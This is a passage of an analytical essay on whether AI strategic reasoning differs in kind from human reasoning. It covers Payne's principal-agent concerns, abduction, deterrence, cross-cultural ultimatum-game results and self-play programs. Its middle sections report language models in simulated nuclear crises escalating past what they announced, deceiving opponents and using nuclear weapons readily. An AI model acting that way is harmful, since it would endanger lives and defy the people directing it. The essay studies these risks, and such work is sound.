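These differences matter most when machines act on people's behalf. In any organisation, the person who wants something done (the *principal*) depends on somebody else (the *agent*) to do it, and the agent may do something different. Payne thought that AI would make this *principal–agent problem* worse.

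Suppose a government orders an AI system in March to keep a strait open. In April the enemy sinks a hospital ship, and the public wants revenge. By June the public may be tired of the war and want a settlement. Payne asked whether the AI should act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it expects them to want in future. A human general shares many of the public's feelings, and so may notice the change without new orders.

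The Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz observed that real wars stay limited partly because the people fighting them have limited aims. Payne feared that a machine that misjudged those aims could escalate far beyond them before anyone stopped it.

More capable machines may get better at predicting what people want. A language model can also take a new order in plain words, which a program maximising a fixed score cannot. But people would still need time to discover what they want, and a faster machine leaves them less time to do so. More speed would therefore widen this part of the gap, which is between the machine and its own side. The machine might still reason about the enemy much as a person would.

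Payne's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings with his advisers, and Payne hears confused and frightened people on the tapes, working out what to do as they went along. Some strategists of the period had recommended a colder method based on game theory, in which a government controls a crisis by being ready to escalate further than its opponent. Payne argues that Kennedy and his advisers could not take emotion out of their decisions, and that this was not necessarily a weakness. AI will make it possible to take emotion out, which he thought was the technology's most radical feature and perhaps its most dangerous.

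The Cuban missile crisis is fairly weak evidence that emotions restrain strategists. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, had the same evolved emotions as everybody else, but he urged Kennedy to attack. Payne himself recounts in a later essay, *Will machines make strategy?* (Engelsberg Ideas), that LeMay compared holding back to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, while the president's brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Both comparisons came from history, which a machine can learn from books. A player who felt no fear but placed a high value on millions of lives might also have avoided a nuclear war, and nobody can rerun the crisis without fear to find out.

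### Does a different origin make a different product?

Payne infers what minds will do from how they came about, and that inference is not always reliable. A child who learned noughts and crosses from her grandfather and a program that has searched every position will draw every game against each other, because good play by both sides leads to a draw. Origins matter more when a question has several reasonable answers, such as whether to forgive an ally who has lied to you. People then rely on what their history has given them, and a machine with a different history may choose differently. Much of strategy involves such questions, so Payne's premises give some reason to expect unfamiliar choices from machines, but they don't show that machines will make them.

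His definition of strategy can also settle the question in advance. In the book he defines it as a human psychological phenomenon. If only people can make strategy, whatever a machine does is different by definition, even if it makes the same choice for the same reasons. A broader definition that does not mention people leaves the question open.

Payne's examples of AI in 2018 included programs that had mastered Go and poker, and he wrote that modern AI "faithfully seeks to maximise its exogenous reward function", meaning a score that comes from outside the program. Such a program has no culture unless its developers supply some. It is much harder to claim that a language model has no culture, though it still has no body or evolved emotions. The 2018 description still partly fits language models, because they are trained with rewards at a later stage. Payne also allowed for exceptions, noting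 that developers might one day program in a copy of human motives, or of the emotions that support them.

### Working out what the enemy is up to

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command in war requires *abduction*, inferring the best explanation for what one has observed, whereas machine learning relies on *induction*, generalising from past cases. They argue that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction, so they are claiming a difference in kind in the strict sense, and one that has nothing to do with emotion. The idea of abduction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, as TechTalks' *Abductive inference* explains.

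In the spring of 1944, German intelligence saw landing craft in south-east England and picked up the radio traffic of a large army there. Armies usually gather near the place they are going to attack, so generalising from past cases suggested an attack at Calais. Abduction means looking for other explanations of the evidence, such as the correct one, that the landing craft were dummies and much of the army did not exist. The German analysts, being human, could make such inferences and still got it wrong, so the ability does not guarantee the right answer.

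A simple program can try to identify its opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, included one as a player in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The program considers four strategies its opponent might be using: always cooperate, always defect, *tit for tat* (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) and *grim trigger* (cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect). After each move, it updates the probability of each strategy using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, and plays the best response to the most likely one.

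Suppose a program like this defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. Each strategy then produces a different sequence of replies (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Opponent's strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D |

If the list is complete, an opponent who plays C, D, C must be using tit for tat. But another player in the tournaments, Alternator, also starts with C, D, C, because it alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent does. In the fourth round, tit for tat would cooperate, but Alternator defects. If the program assumes that nobody makes mistakes, it has now ruled out every explanation on its list. Choosing among known explanations is a calculation, but the harder part of abduction is thinking of one that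 is not on the list, and Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest there.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also entered language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small and cheap even by 2025 standards, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that in many of these, a model worked out which classic strategy it was facing and adjusted to it, and that Gemini did this especially well. That looks like abduction, but tit for tat and its relatives are famous, so the models may have been choosing from a list of strategies in their training text.

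In one less impressive printed explanation, a Gemini model predicted its opponent's next move from how often the opponent had defected, when it needed to work out why. The opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, so Gemini concluded that the opponent would probably defect again. But the opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit for tat, which opens by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini must have provoked both defections by defecting in the first two rounds.

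Newer models at least consider rival explanations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. One noticed that its opponent had not acted as announced, considered whether this was deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and decided to assume deception. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although Payne thinks Claude did it on purpose. A proper test would need opponents whose behaviour has an explanation that no text describes, and people playing the same games for comparison.

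Hunter and Bowen's argument also has a weakness that does not depend on experiments. Like Payne, they infer what a mind can do from how it came about. Machine learning is inductive in that developers adjust a system until it fits many examples, but the finished system may do something other than generalise from examples. A neural network can learn addition from a set of sums and then correctly add numbers that were not in the set. Natural selection, too, only keeps what has worked before, and it produced people who can reason abductively.

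Hunter and Bowen consider *undecidability* the biggest obstacle for AI in war. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer every instance of it. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complicated enough to contain such problems, and war is at least as complicated. But generals can't solve undecidable problems either, and a machine can act on a decent guess just as they do.

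### Threatening something with no fear of death

*The danger of AI in war*, an opinion piece in The Strategist, argues that people have a reason to negotiate because they want to survive, and that AI has no instinct for self-preservation. If that is right, threats that restrain people might not restrain a machine.

Deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose, but that doesn't have to be its life. Suppose a program's score doesn't depend on its own survival. It earns 10 points for capturing a hill, but attacking carries a 50% chance of provoking a missile strike that destroys a city. If the program loses 1,000 points when the city is destroyed, attacking is worth 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −490 points on average, so it will leave the hill alone. If the city doesn't affect its score, attacking is worth 10 points, and no threat to the city can deter it.

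A program may also have reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so, since it cannot capture the hill if the enemy destroys the program first. That reason lasts only as long as the task. If the program can take the hill only by destroying itself, and nothing else affects its score, it will do so. Most people would not, though some soldiers have. Heads of government seldom risk their own lives in the wars they start. Threats usually influence them by endangering other things they value, such as their people and their hold on power.

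A machine may well be impossible to deter if its developers leave the wrong things out of its goals. This is a real danger because they could easily do it by accident. But they could correct the mistake by changing the goals, without giving the machine a fear of death.

Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) quotes a commentator who worries that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. A program can subtract 1,000 points for the loss of a city without understanding what a city is. War games are a poor test of how much this matters, because no real city is at stake for the human players either.

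### How Payne's view changed

Payne has revised his view as AI has changed. In a Carnegie Council interview (2021) about his new book, *I, Warbot*, he still thought AI was revolutionary mainly in a psychological sense, because non-human minds would now make decisions about killing. But he expected people to stay involved at the top level of strategy for the rest of his lifetime. Strategists at that level face questions that include what the enemy intends and what their own side wants, and he thought machines struggled with such questions because answering them takes imagination and empathy.

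He also described a recent war game at RAND in which human players imagined that both sides had machines able to make strategic decisions. As he remembered it, each side assumed that the other's machine would be quick to escalate, so both escalated quickly. As far as he knew, no computer took part. The game is evidence of what people may do when they believe they are facing a machine, but little evidence of how the machine would reason.

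Then Payne asked a language model how probable a Russian invasion of Ukraine was. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, months before the full-scale invasion. Nine of its ten answers were "likely", and its output discussed Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights. Payne concluded in Engelsberg Ideas that such models seem to have absorbed some human psychology from language, though they lack embodied thinking and evolved emotions. This was a large change from what he had said in 2021. But ten answers about one event are weak evidence that a model can infer what people are thinking, and a model that always predicted invasions would have been right all ten times.

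By 2026 Payne was writing for King's College London that all three models in his nuclear simulation "understand that strategy is psychology". Several of his 2018 predictions fit those models badly. Claude Sonnet 4 justified escalation partly by arguing that retreat would damage its leader's "personal legacy". GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it was about to lose at a deadline. Payne had also predicted that AI would avoid the human failing of excessive optimism, but GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed. Gemini 3 Flash erred in the other direction.

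None of this shows that the models have pride or loss aversion. They were playing national leaders, and may have talked about their legacies because leaders in books do. A player without loss aversion would also have reason to gamble when defeat is otherwise certain, because any chance of winning is better than none.

Payne has kept the part of the original argument that concerns fear. The models used small nuclear weapons readily, and Common Dreams reported that they showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even after reminders of what it would do. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, since no crisis has yet tested it enough to break it. Alternatively, the models may have been repeating what people wrote, since their training data include a great deal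 of Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

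## Is human strategic reasoning largely a matter of learned norms and tools?

The main alternative to Payne's account holds that people handle most strategic situations by following norms they learned from others and using tools that others invented. A *social norm* is a shared expectation of how to act in a situation, upheld by approval and sanction. People also learn the historical analogies they use. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Robert Kennedy invoked Pearl Harbor and General LeMay invoked Munich. Since norms and tools pass from person to person, a machine might acquire them too, without having a body or emotions.

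The supporters of this view come from economics, sociology, psychology and anthropology, and they disagree with each other about a good deal.

### Heads, noon and the Yalu river

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes asking 42 people to name heads or tails, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six said heads. The payoffs don't favour heads, but it stands out, which makes it a focal point. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City, Grand Central Station was the most popular place and nearly everyone chose noon. His respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central, so which place seemed obvious depended partly on where they lived.

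Schelling thought enemies find limits in the same way. In the Korean War, American bombers did not attack targets beyond the Yalu river, and China did not attack American bases in Japan, although neither side had signed an agreement. A river can serve as a limit, unlike a line ten miles north of it, because both sides expect it to.

Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues (2014) proposed that people also coordinate by *virtual bargaining*, in which they ask themselves what they would agree on if they could talk and, if the answer is clear, act as though they had agreed. In a later experiment, one player could see which boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and could mark boxes for a partner who couldn't see. Players with only one marker used it to mean "open this" when only one box held bananas, and switched to "avoid this" when only one box held a scorpion.

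Nobody had taught them either rule, so they were working it out themselves. Virtual bargaining therefore supports only part of the case for learned norms. People need shared knowledge to settle on Grand Central, but they can also invent a convention on the spot.

### When people follow a norm

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two ways of deciding. Under a *logic of consequences*, people compare the likely results of their options. Under a *logic of appropriateness*, they ask what sort of situation they are in and what someone in their position ought to do. For example, a judge steps aside when her brother is the defendant, and she doesn't need to estimate the effects of staying on the case.

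The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that someone follows a norm if she believes that enough other people follow it and that enough of them think she should too. If she lacks either belief, she may break the norm, even if her values have not changed. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested this on people who could share some money with a stranger or keep it. Participants who learned that earlier players had approved of sharing but had mostly kept the money tended to keep it too.

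Game theorists also have a use for norms, because many games have more than one equilibrium. Backward induction predicts the smallest possible offer in the ultimatum game, but *Evolution and the ultimatum game* points out that an even split can also be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder will reject anything below half, the proposer's best response is to offer half. The same reasoning applies to a third or a quarter, so the rules of the game don't determine which split the players should expect. If norms determine it, societies with different norms should play differently.

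### One game in fifteen societies

Until the late 1990s, economists had run the ultimatum game almost entirely with university students, who most often offer half wherever they live. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% on average, and responders rejected only one of 21 offers.

This was odd enough that a dozen field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies. They reported the results in Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), *In Search of Homo Economicus*, and at greater length in Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*. Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, usually for a day's wages or more. The figures below come from the 2005 article.

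| Society | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | responders saw made-up offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

(The 2001 article puts the range at 26% to 58%. The two articles differ slightly on several averages.)

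Two features of a society predicted its average offer. One was how much people's livelihoods depended on working with others outside the family. The Lamalera hunt whales in canoes that need a dozen or more people, while the Machiguenga seldom work with anyone but relatives. The other was how much people bought and sold in markets. Together, the two features explained 68% of the variance between group averages in the 2001 analysis. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

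The 68% applies only to societies' average offers. In the 2005 analysis, a player's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and most of the variation was between people in the same society. There were also few societies, and the researchers themselves ranked them on the two features.

The researchers' methods probably did not produce the differences. Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga and with graduate students in Los Angeles, and the students offered 48%. Offers can also differ within one country. *Psychological Traces of China's Socio-Economic Reforms in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* reports that Chinese people born by 1950 offered 53.8% on average, and two younger groups about 46%. The oldest group had grown up in a different economy, but age itself could also explain their higher offers, and the comparison can't separate the two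 explanations.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players facing an unfamiliar game compared it to a familiar situation. The Orma of Kenya played a *public-goods game*, in which people can pay into a common fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally. They soon named it after *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and contributed generously. Aché hunters often leave their catch at the edge of camp, claim to have had no luck, and let others find the meat and share it. In the experiment, the Aché made generous offers although nobody punished stingy ones.

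The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones, which neither greed nor a dislike of being cheated can explain. In their societies, accepting a large gift obliges the receiver to return the favor at a time the giver chooses. This explanation is persuasive, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

Whether a program's play looks human depends on which society it is compared with. A program that offered 26% would look inhuman beside students in Los Angeles but normal among the Machiguenga, and a responder that accepted everything would fit in well with the Tsimane. A program that always made the smallest possible offer would still be outside the human range, because proposers did not commonly do this in any of the study's 15 societies.

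### Refusing seven coins out of ten

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, extend the idea that people search for a familiar situation into a general account of how people decide. In their account, each person has something like a language model in the brain, trained by the surrounding culture. The person decides by *predictive pattern completion*, continuing a description of the situation in a likely way, much as a language model continues a sentence.

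Their example is a choice between an apple and a banana, but the model can also apply to bargaining. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers an Au villager seven coins out of ten.

1. He takes in the situation: somebody is offering me seven of the ten coins, and if I refuse, neither of us gets anything.
2. The situation prompts a search of his memory, which returns the closest match. His uncle once accepted a pig he had not asked for, and spent years repaying the giver.
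3. He asks what kind of situation this is. The likely completion is that it is an unsolicited gift.
4. He asks what kind of person he is. He is someone who stays out of debt.
5. He asks, in the wording that Leibo and colleagues take from March and Olsen, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Such a person refuses.
6. He refuses, and the episode goes into his memory, where it can influence later decisions.

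Each answer becomes part of the description that he completes next. The questions stand for kinds of information that the brain combines, so he doesn't have to put them to himself in words. A student in Los Angeles might go through the same steps but remember winning a raffle, see the coins as a windfall, and take them.

The model produces probabilities, so the villager might sometimes accept. Suppose he would accept seven coins 60% of the time, but the probability falls to 30% after he hears his neighbours laughing at a man who took too large a gift. In this model, the laughter is a *sanction*, a sign of social disapproval that makes one action less likely and another more likely. It changes his behaviour even though nobody has punished him.

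Leibo and colleagues define a *convention* as a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. So replacing all of a villager's memories of people refusing large gifts with memories of people accepting them would make him more likely to accept one. They define a *norm* as behaviour that is supported, among people who are mostly strangers, by a convention about what to approve and disapprove of.

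The model also distinguishes rules people can state from habits they can't explain. A newcomer to the village might have to recall a rule about gifts each time. After enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network, and refusing feels right. Leibo and colleagues think such *implicit norms* change through further repetition and hardly at all through argument.

### Rationality as one norm among others

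The villager could instead have asked what his options were, what would follow from each, and which had the highest expected value. He would then have accepted, because accepting gets him seven coins and refusing gets him none.

Leibo and colleagues argue that calculation is also a learned routine, and that people choose which routine to use by pattern completion too. Fields such as economics and engineering teach and enforce calculation. Journals reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may be in trouble at work. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect what people do, but deny that a built-in drive to maximise something has to explain this.

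They offer Hadza bow makers as an example of skill without this sort of calculation. The bows provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet, yet researchers found that expert makers did not know some of the design's trade-offs. Many explained their choices by saying that this was how the Hadza did it, or how the elders had taught them.

There is some evidence that training also affects strategic choices. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) had American students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. About 60% of economics students defected, compared with 39% of other students. But people who are already inclined to defect may be more likely to study economics.

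Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is also simpler than rational-choice theories, because nobody has to specify in advance what a person wants. This is doubtful, because somebody still has to supply a trained network and a set of memories, which contain far more adjustable detail than a payoff table. The memory of the uncle's pig makes the model refuse seven coins, but a different memory would make it refuse three, or accept anything. A theory that can fit nearly any behaviour gains little support from fitting behaviour already observed.

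*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the theory, says that it does not describe how humans "really are" and that people should judge a theory by its usefulness. That limits what the model can show about machines. If one model predicted both people and language models well, this would count against a difference in kind by the prediction test, but it would not establish that the two compute in the same way. The 2026 paper cites studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas, but the people in those studies were following speech or text, not bargaining.

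The model also starts with adults who already have a culture. Leibo and colleagues leave open how much of the ability to acquire a culture is inherited, so they don't refute Payne's claim that evolution shaped human strategy.

### Charts, rules of thumb and ladders

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another timed and recorded the measurements, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was roughly where the lines crossed. No single sailor did the whole calculation, and the chart let the crew draw lines instead of doing trigonometry.

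The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) went further and argued that a tool can be part of someone's mind. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. On their view, the deck of cards the fugitive uses to choose randomly among the three bridges could count as part of his reasoning, if he relies on it as the man relies on his notebook.

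Strategists have tools of their own, such as game theory, which had no general version before the twentieth century. In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published a 44-rung ladder of escalation, running from a crisis that neither side takes very seriously to all-out nuclear war. The US Army teaches its officers a seven-step planning procedure, and puts it in a manual because they can't be relied on to follow it unprompted. They draw up several courses of action, play each one through against the enemy's likely responses, and compare the results, which is close to the calculating routine in Leibo's model.

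Other tools are simple enough to use in one's head. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people have a toolbox of rules that ignore most of the available information. With one of them, *take-the-best*, a person compares two options one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and chooses as soon as a clue separates them. Suppose an analyst must say which of two neighbouring countries is more likely to attack. Both have called up their reserves, so that clue doesn't help. Only one has moved field hospitals to the border, so she names that one and stops. A few lines of code can implement this rule. Choosing the right rule and the right clues is harder, and Gigerenzer thinks that many such rules depend on evolved abilities, such as recognising faces and names.

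In *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology* (Ross, 2022), the economist and philosopher Don Ross favours the view that minds are largely social products, so that society shapes the players as well as their tools. Children learn from their parents to describe themselves as having beliefs and wishes, and people then hold each other to these descriptions, which makes everyone easier to predict and coordinate with. Ross also prefers to treat norms as conventions that a society inherits from its history, whereas other economists derive them from individual preferences for fairness.

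Ross casts doubt on loss aversion, one of the human traits that Payne expected machines to lack. People who own a mug often ask more for it than they would pay to buy one, and economists have treated this as a sign of loss aversion. But Ross cites work by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler in which the effect appears or disappears depending on how the experiment is set up. He also cites a study in which a model with no special term for losses predicted choices better than the standard model, which has one. Many other experiments find loss aversion, so the question is still open. If loss aversion depends heavily on circumstances, it is a weaker basis for claiming a fixed difference between people and machines.

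Payne has a fair reply to the argument from tools. Armies write procedures for their officers because frightened or overconfident people make predictable mistakes, and a procedure doesn't remove the fear. In Payne's interpretation of the tapes, Kennedy's advisers stayed frightened even though they had less emotional methods available.

### What a machine can learn from the record

People have written down many of their norms and tools. Military manuals give the steps of a planning procedure, memoirs describe what generals did and how others judged them, and advice columns explain when to forgive a relative. A language model learns to predict text like this. Leibo and colleagues assume that a model trained on enough of a culture's writing is a good stand-in for what adults in that culture share. They note that a model trained only on text from 1950 would learn very different ideas about authority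 and the sexes from one trained on text from 2025.

The 2024 paper illustrates the difference this makes with a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected this to be hard because somebody would have to build every exception into the robot's score. A language model already has the information that people want their phones back, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Its training text also describes many generals who stopped firing once a border was secure.

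Leibo and colleagues expect such a model to fail mostly by losing track of its role, and rarely by pursuing an alien goal. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because they were contrasting language models with systems trained by reward, and developers now use rewards much more in training language models.

Some of what people learn is never written down. Most people can't state the rule for how close to stand to a stranger, although a model may pick up some unstated rules from the many examples in novels and news reports. The sailors Hutchins studied learned much of their work by standing next to someone who could already do it. The written record also covers some societies better than others. Much of what a language model could learn about how the Machiguenga bargain comes from the anthropologists who visited them, so a model may miss the norms of societies that write little.

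### Does a norm need anger behind it?

Norms last only if somebody enforces them, and doing so can leave the enforcer worse off. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes *costly punishment* as punishing norm-breakers at a personal loss that nobody is likely to repay. Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is one example. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) studied another example in a public-goods game with groups of four.

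Each of four players started with 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. Every point in the fund returned 0.4 points to each player. If everyone put in 20, everyone ended with 32. But if one player kept his 20 while the others put in all of theirs, he ended with 44 and they ended with 24. In some rounds, players could then spend points to punish each other, and each point spent took three points from the person punished. If the three contributors spent two points each, they dropped from 24 to 22 and the free rider dropped from 44 to 26, which was less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

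Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not expect to gain if a free rider behaved better later. Most players punished anyway. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. Most players also said they would feel considerable anger if they met a free rider.

This is a serious problem for the view that machines can simply take over human norms. If people pay to punish because they are angry, then players who copied the norm of contributing but had nothing that worked like anger might not enforce it. A free rider among them would do better than the rest, and the norm could collapse. The argument resembles Frank's point that emotions can make threats credible, but here the anger protects a whole group.

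The evidence that anger causes the punishment is weaker than the evidence that people punish. Players reported how they would feel in an imagined encounter, and anger might accompany a decision to punish without causing it. An experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser (2005) comes closer to testing the cause. They let some responders in an ultimatum game send the proposer a written message along with their decision. These responders rejected very low offers only about half as often as those who could not send one. So people seem to reject partly to express something, and a message can partly serve that purpose without the responder giving up money.

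Supporters of the norm account can also point out that culture teaches people what to be angry about. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar public-goods game in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had. An inherited capacity for anger can't by itself explain why players punished generosity much more in Athens than in Boston. Henrich and colleagues combine the two explanations. They suspect that situations trigger emotions, such as anxiety at receiving a large gift, and that a person's society affects which situations do so.

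Enforcement outside the laboratory also often demands less of the enforcer. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) reviewed the anthropological evidence and found little sign that individuals in small societies commonly make large sacrifices to punish others on their own. People gossip about wrongdoers, mock them and avoid them, or they act together so that nobody bears much of the burden. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved badly. The prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns what a prime minister is supposed to do. Large societies also pay judges and tax inspectors to enforce rules, which they can do without feeling anger.

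A group of machines might be able to enforce norms without anger if its members can criticize each other with little effort or risk, or if the group has something like a court. But a sanction works only on a player who has some reason to avoid it. Gossip has little effect on someone who doesn't care what others think and will never deal with them again.

### Doing what people do, and being held to it

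A language model that has read about the ultimatum game may say that it would reject an offer of two coins out of ten, but this may not show whether it actually would. Similarly, an actor who returns a lost purse because it is in the script doesn't show whether he would return one he found in the street. In *Bicchieri's* terms, the model may have learned what people do and what they approve of without having any preference for conforming to it.

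Leibo and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing stated rules from implicit norms. They compare a rule that somebody recalls to an instruction in a language model's prompt, and an implicit norm to a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the weights usually makes a behaviour more robust than asking for it in a prompt. On this view, a norm binds a player to the extent that the player keeps following it despite temptation and clever arguments, whatever the player feels.

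Experimenters can test whether a norm binds people in this way by increasing the amount of money they lose by following it. Henrich and colleagues cite American experiments in which the sum to be divided was $400, and some responders still rejected offers of around 20%, giving up about $80. A language model loses nothing by rejecting imaginary coins. A better test would give the model a task it has been trained to complete, make accepting an insulting offer the only way to complete it, and then vary the wording and the audience.

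People also enforce norms on each other, for example by telling the village when a neighbour cheats them. When a model behaves badly, its developer can retrain it, which works somewhat like a sanction because it makes the behaviour less likely in future, but the other player usually can't do this. Someone cheated by a model may have nobody to tell except the company that made it, unless somebody sets up a system of reputations or fines that affects what the model can do next.

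## How do machines play when they have not learned from people?

A language model learns human norms from text, so it cannot show how a machine would play without them. A program that has learned only by self-play, against copies of itself, gives much better evidence. If Payne is right that minds without a human inheritance produce a different kind of strategy, the difference should be easiest to see in these programs.

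In two-player contests, programs trained by playing against themselves play better than any person, often with moves that people can learn to understand. In games that require cooperation, the same training can produce programs that cooperate poorly with people, and more computing power alone doesn't fix this.

### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns in a similar way. Each has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. The training goes roughly like this:

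1. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense.
2. At each turn, the program searches through possible continuations, spending most of its time on moves that the network rates highly. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays that move, its copy replies in the same way, and they continue to the end of the game.
4. The developers' software adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to what the search chose, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
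5. The next games start from a better network, which also makes the search better.

Self-play works well in a *two-player zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, a player who uses it will not lose on average. Idealised versions of self-play approach this strategy without relying on human habits.

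### Bluffing without nerves

In poker, self-play can produce behaviour that people associate with courage and deceit. Suppose Ann and Bob each put $1 in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and Bob can't see it. She can bet another $1 or give up the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold, or call by paying $1 to see the card.

If Ann bets only on winning cards, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets, and she breaks even. But if Bob always folds, Ann can win the pot by betting on a losing card, so she starts to bluff. Once she bluffs often, Bob does better by calling. With a suitable training method, their average play settles with Ann bluffing on a third of her losing cards and Bob calling two-thirds of her bets.

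At that point, one in four of Ann's bets is a bluff. Calling wins Bob $3 when she is bluffing and costs him $1 when she isn't, so on average he gains nothing. Ann wins about 33 cents a hand whether Bob always calls, always folds or mixes the two.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, learned to bluff through a much larger version of this process. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. A program only needs to bluff at the right frequency, without the steady nerves a person may need, so bluffing is weak evidence that a player has feelings.

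An unbeatable strategy can also earn less than one that exploits an opponent's mistakes. If Bob always folded, Ann could bluff with every losing card and win $1 a hand instead of 33 cents. A good human player looks for such habits, but a program that sticks to the equilibrium does not adjust to them.

### Was move 37 beyond people?

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game is the standard example of a machine playing as no person would. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and concluded that the program was creative.

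AlphaGo first learned from people. Smartmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech anniversary article, explains that AlphaGo's first network studied 30 million positions from strong players' games before AlphaGo improved by playing itself. Those games enabled it to estimate what a human would do. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat an older version 100–0 after three days, so the human games weren't necessary for AlphaGo's strength.

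People can also play moves this rare. AlphaGo put the odds at 1 in 10,000 for a move that Lee played in the fourth game, the only one he won.

A better test of whether a machine's moves are beyond people is whether people can learn from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs appeared, moves that left a familiar sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' scale, but afterwards they scored only about 0.09 lower.

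The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the same data suggest AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. A separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, described in the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI.

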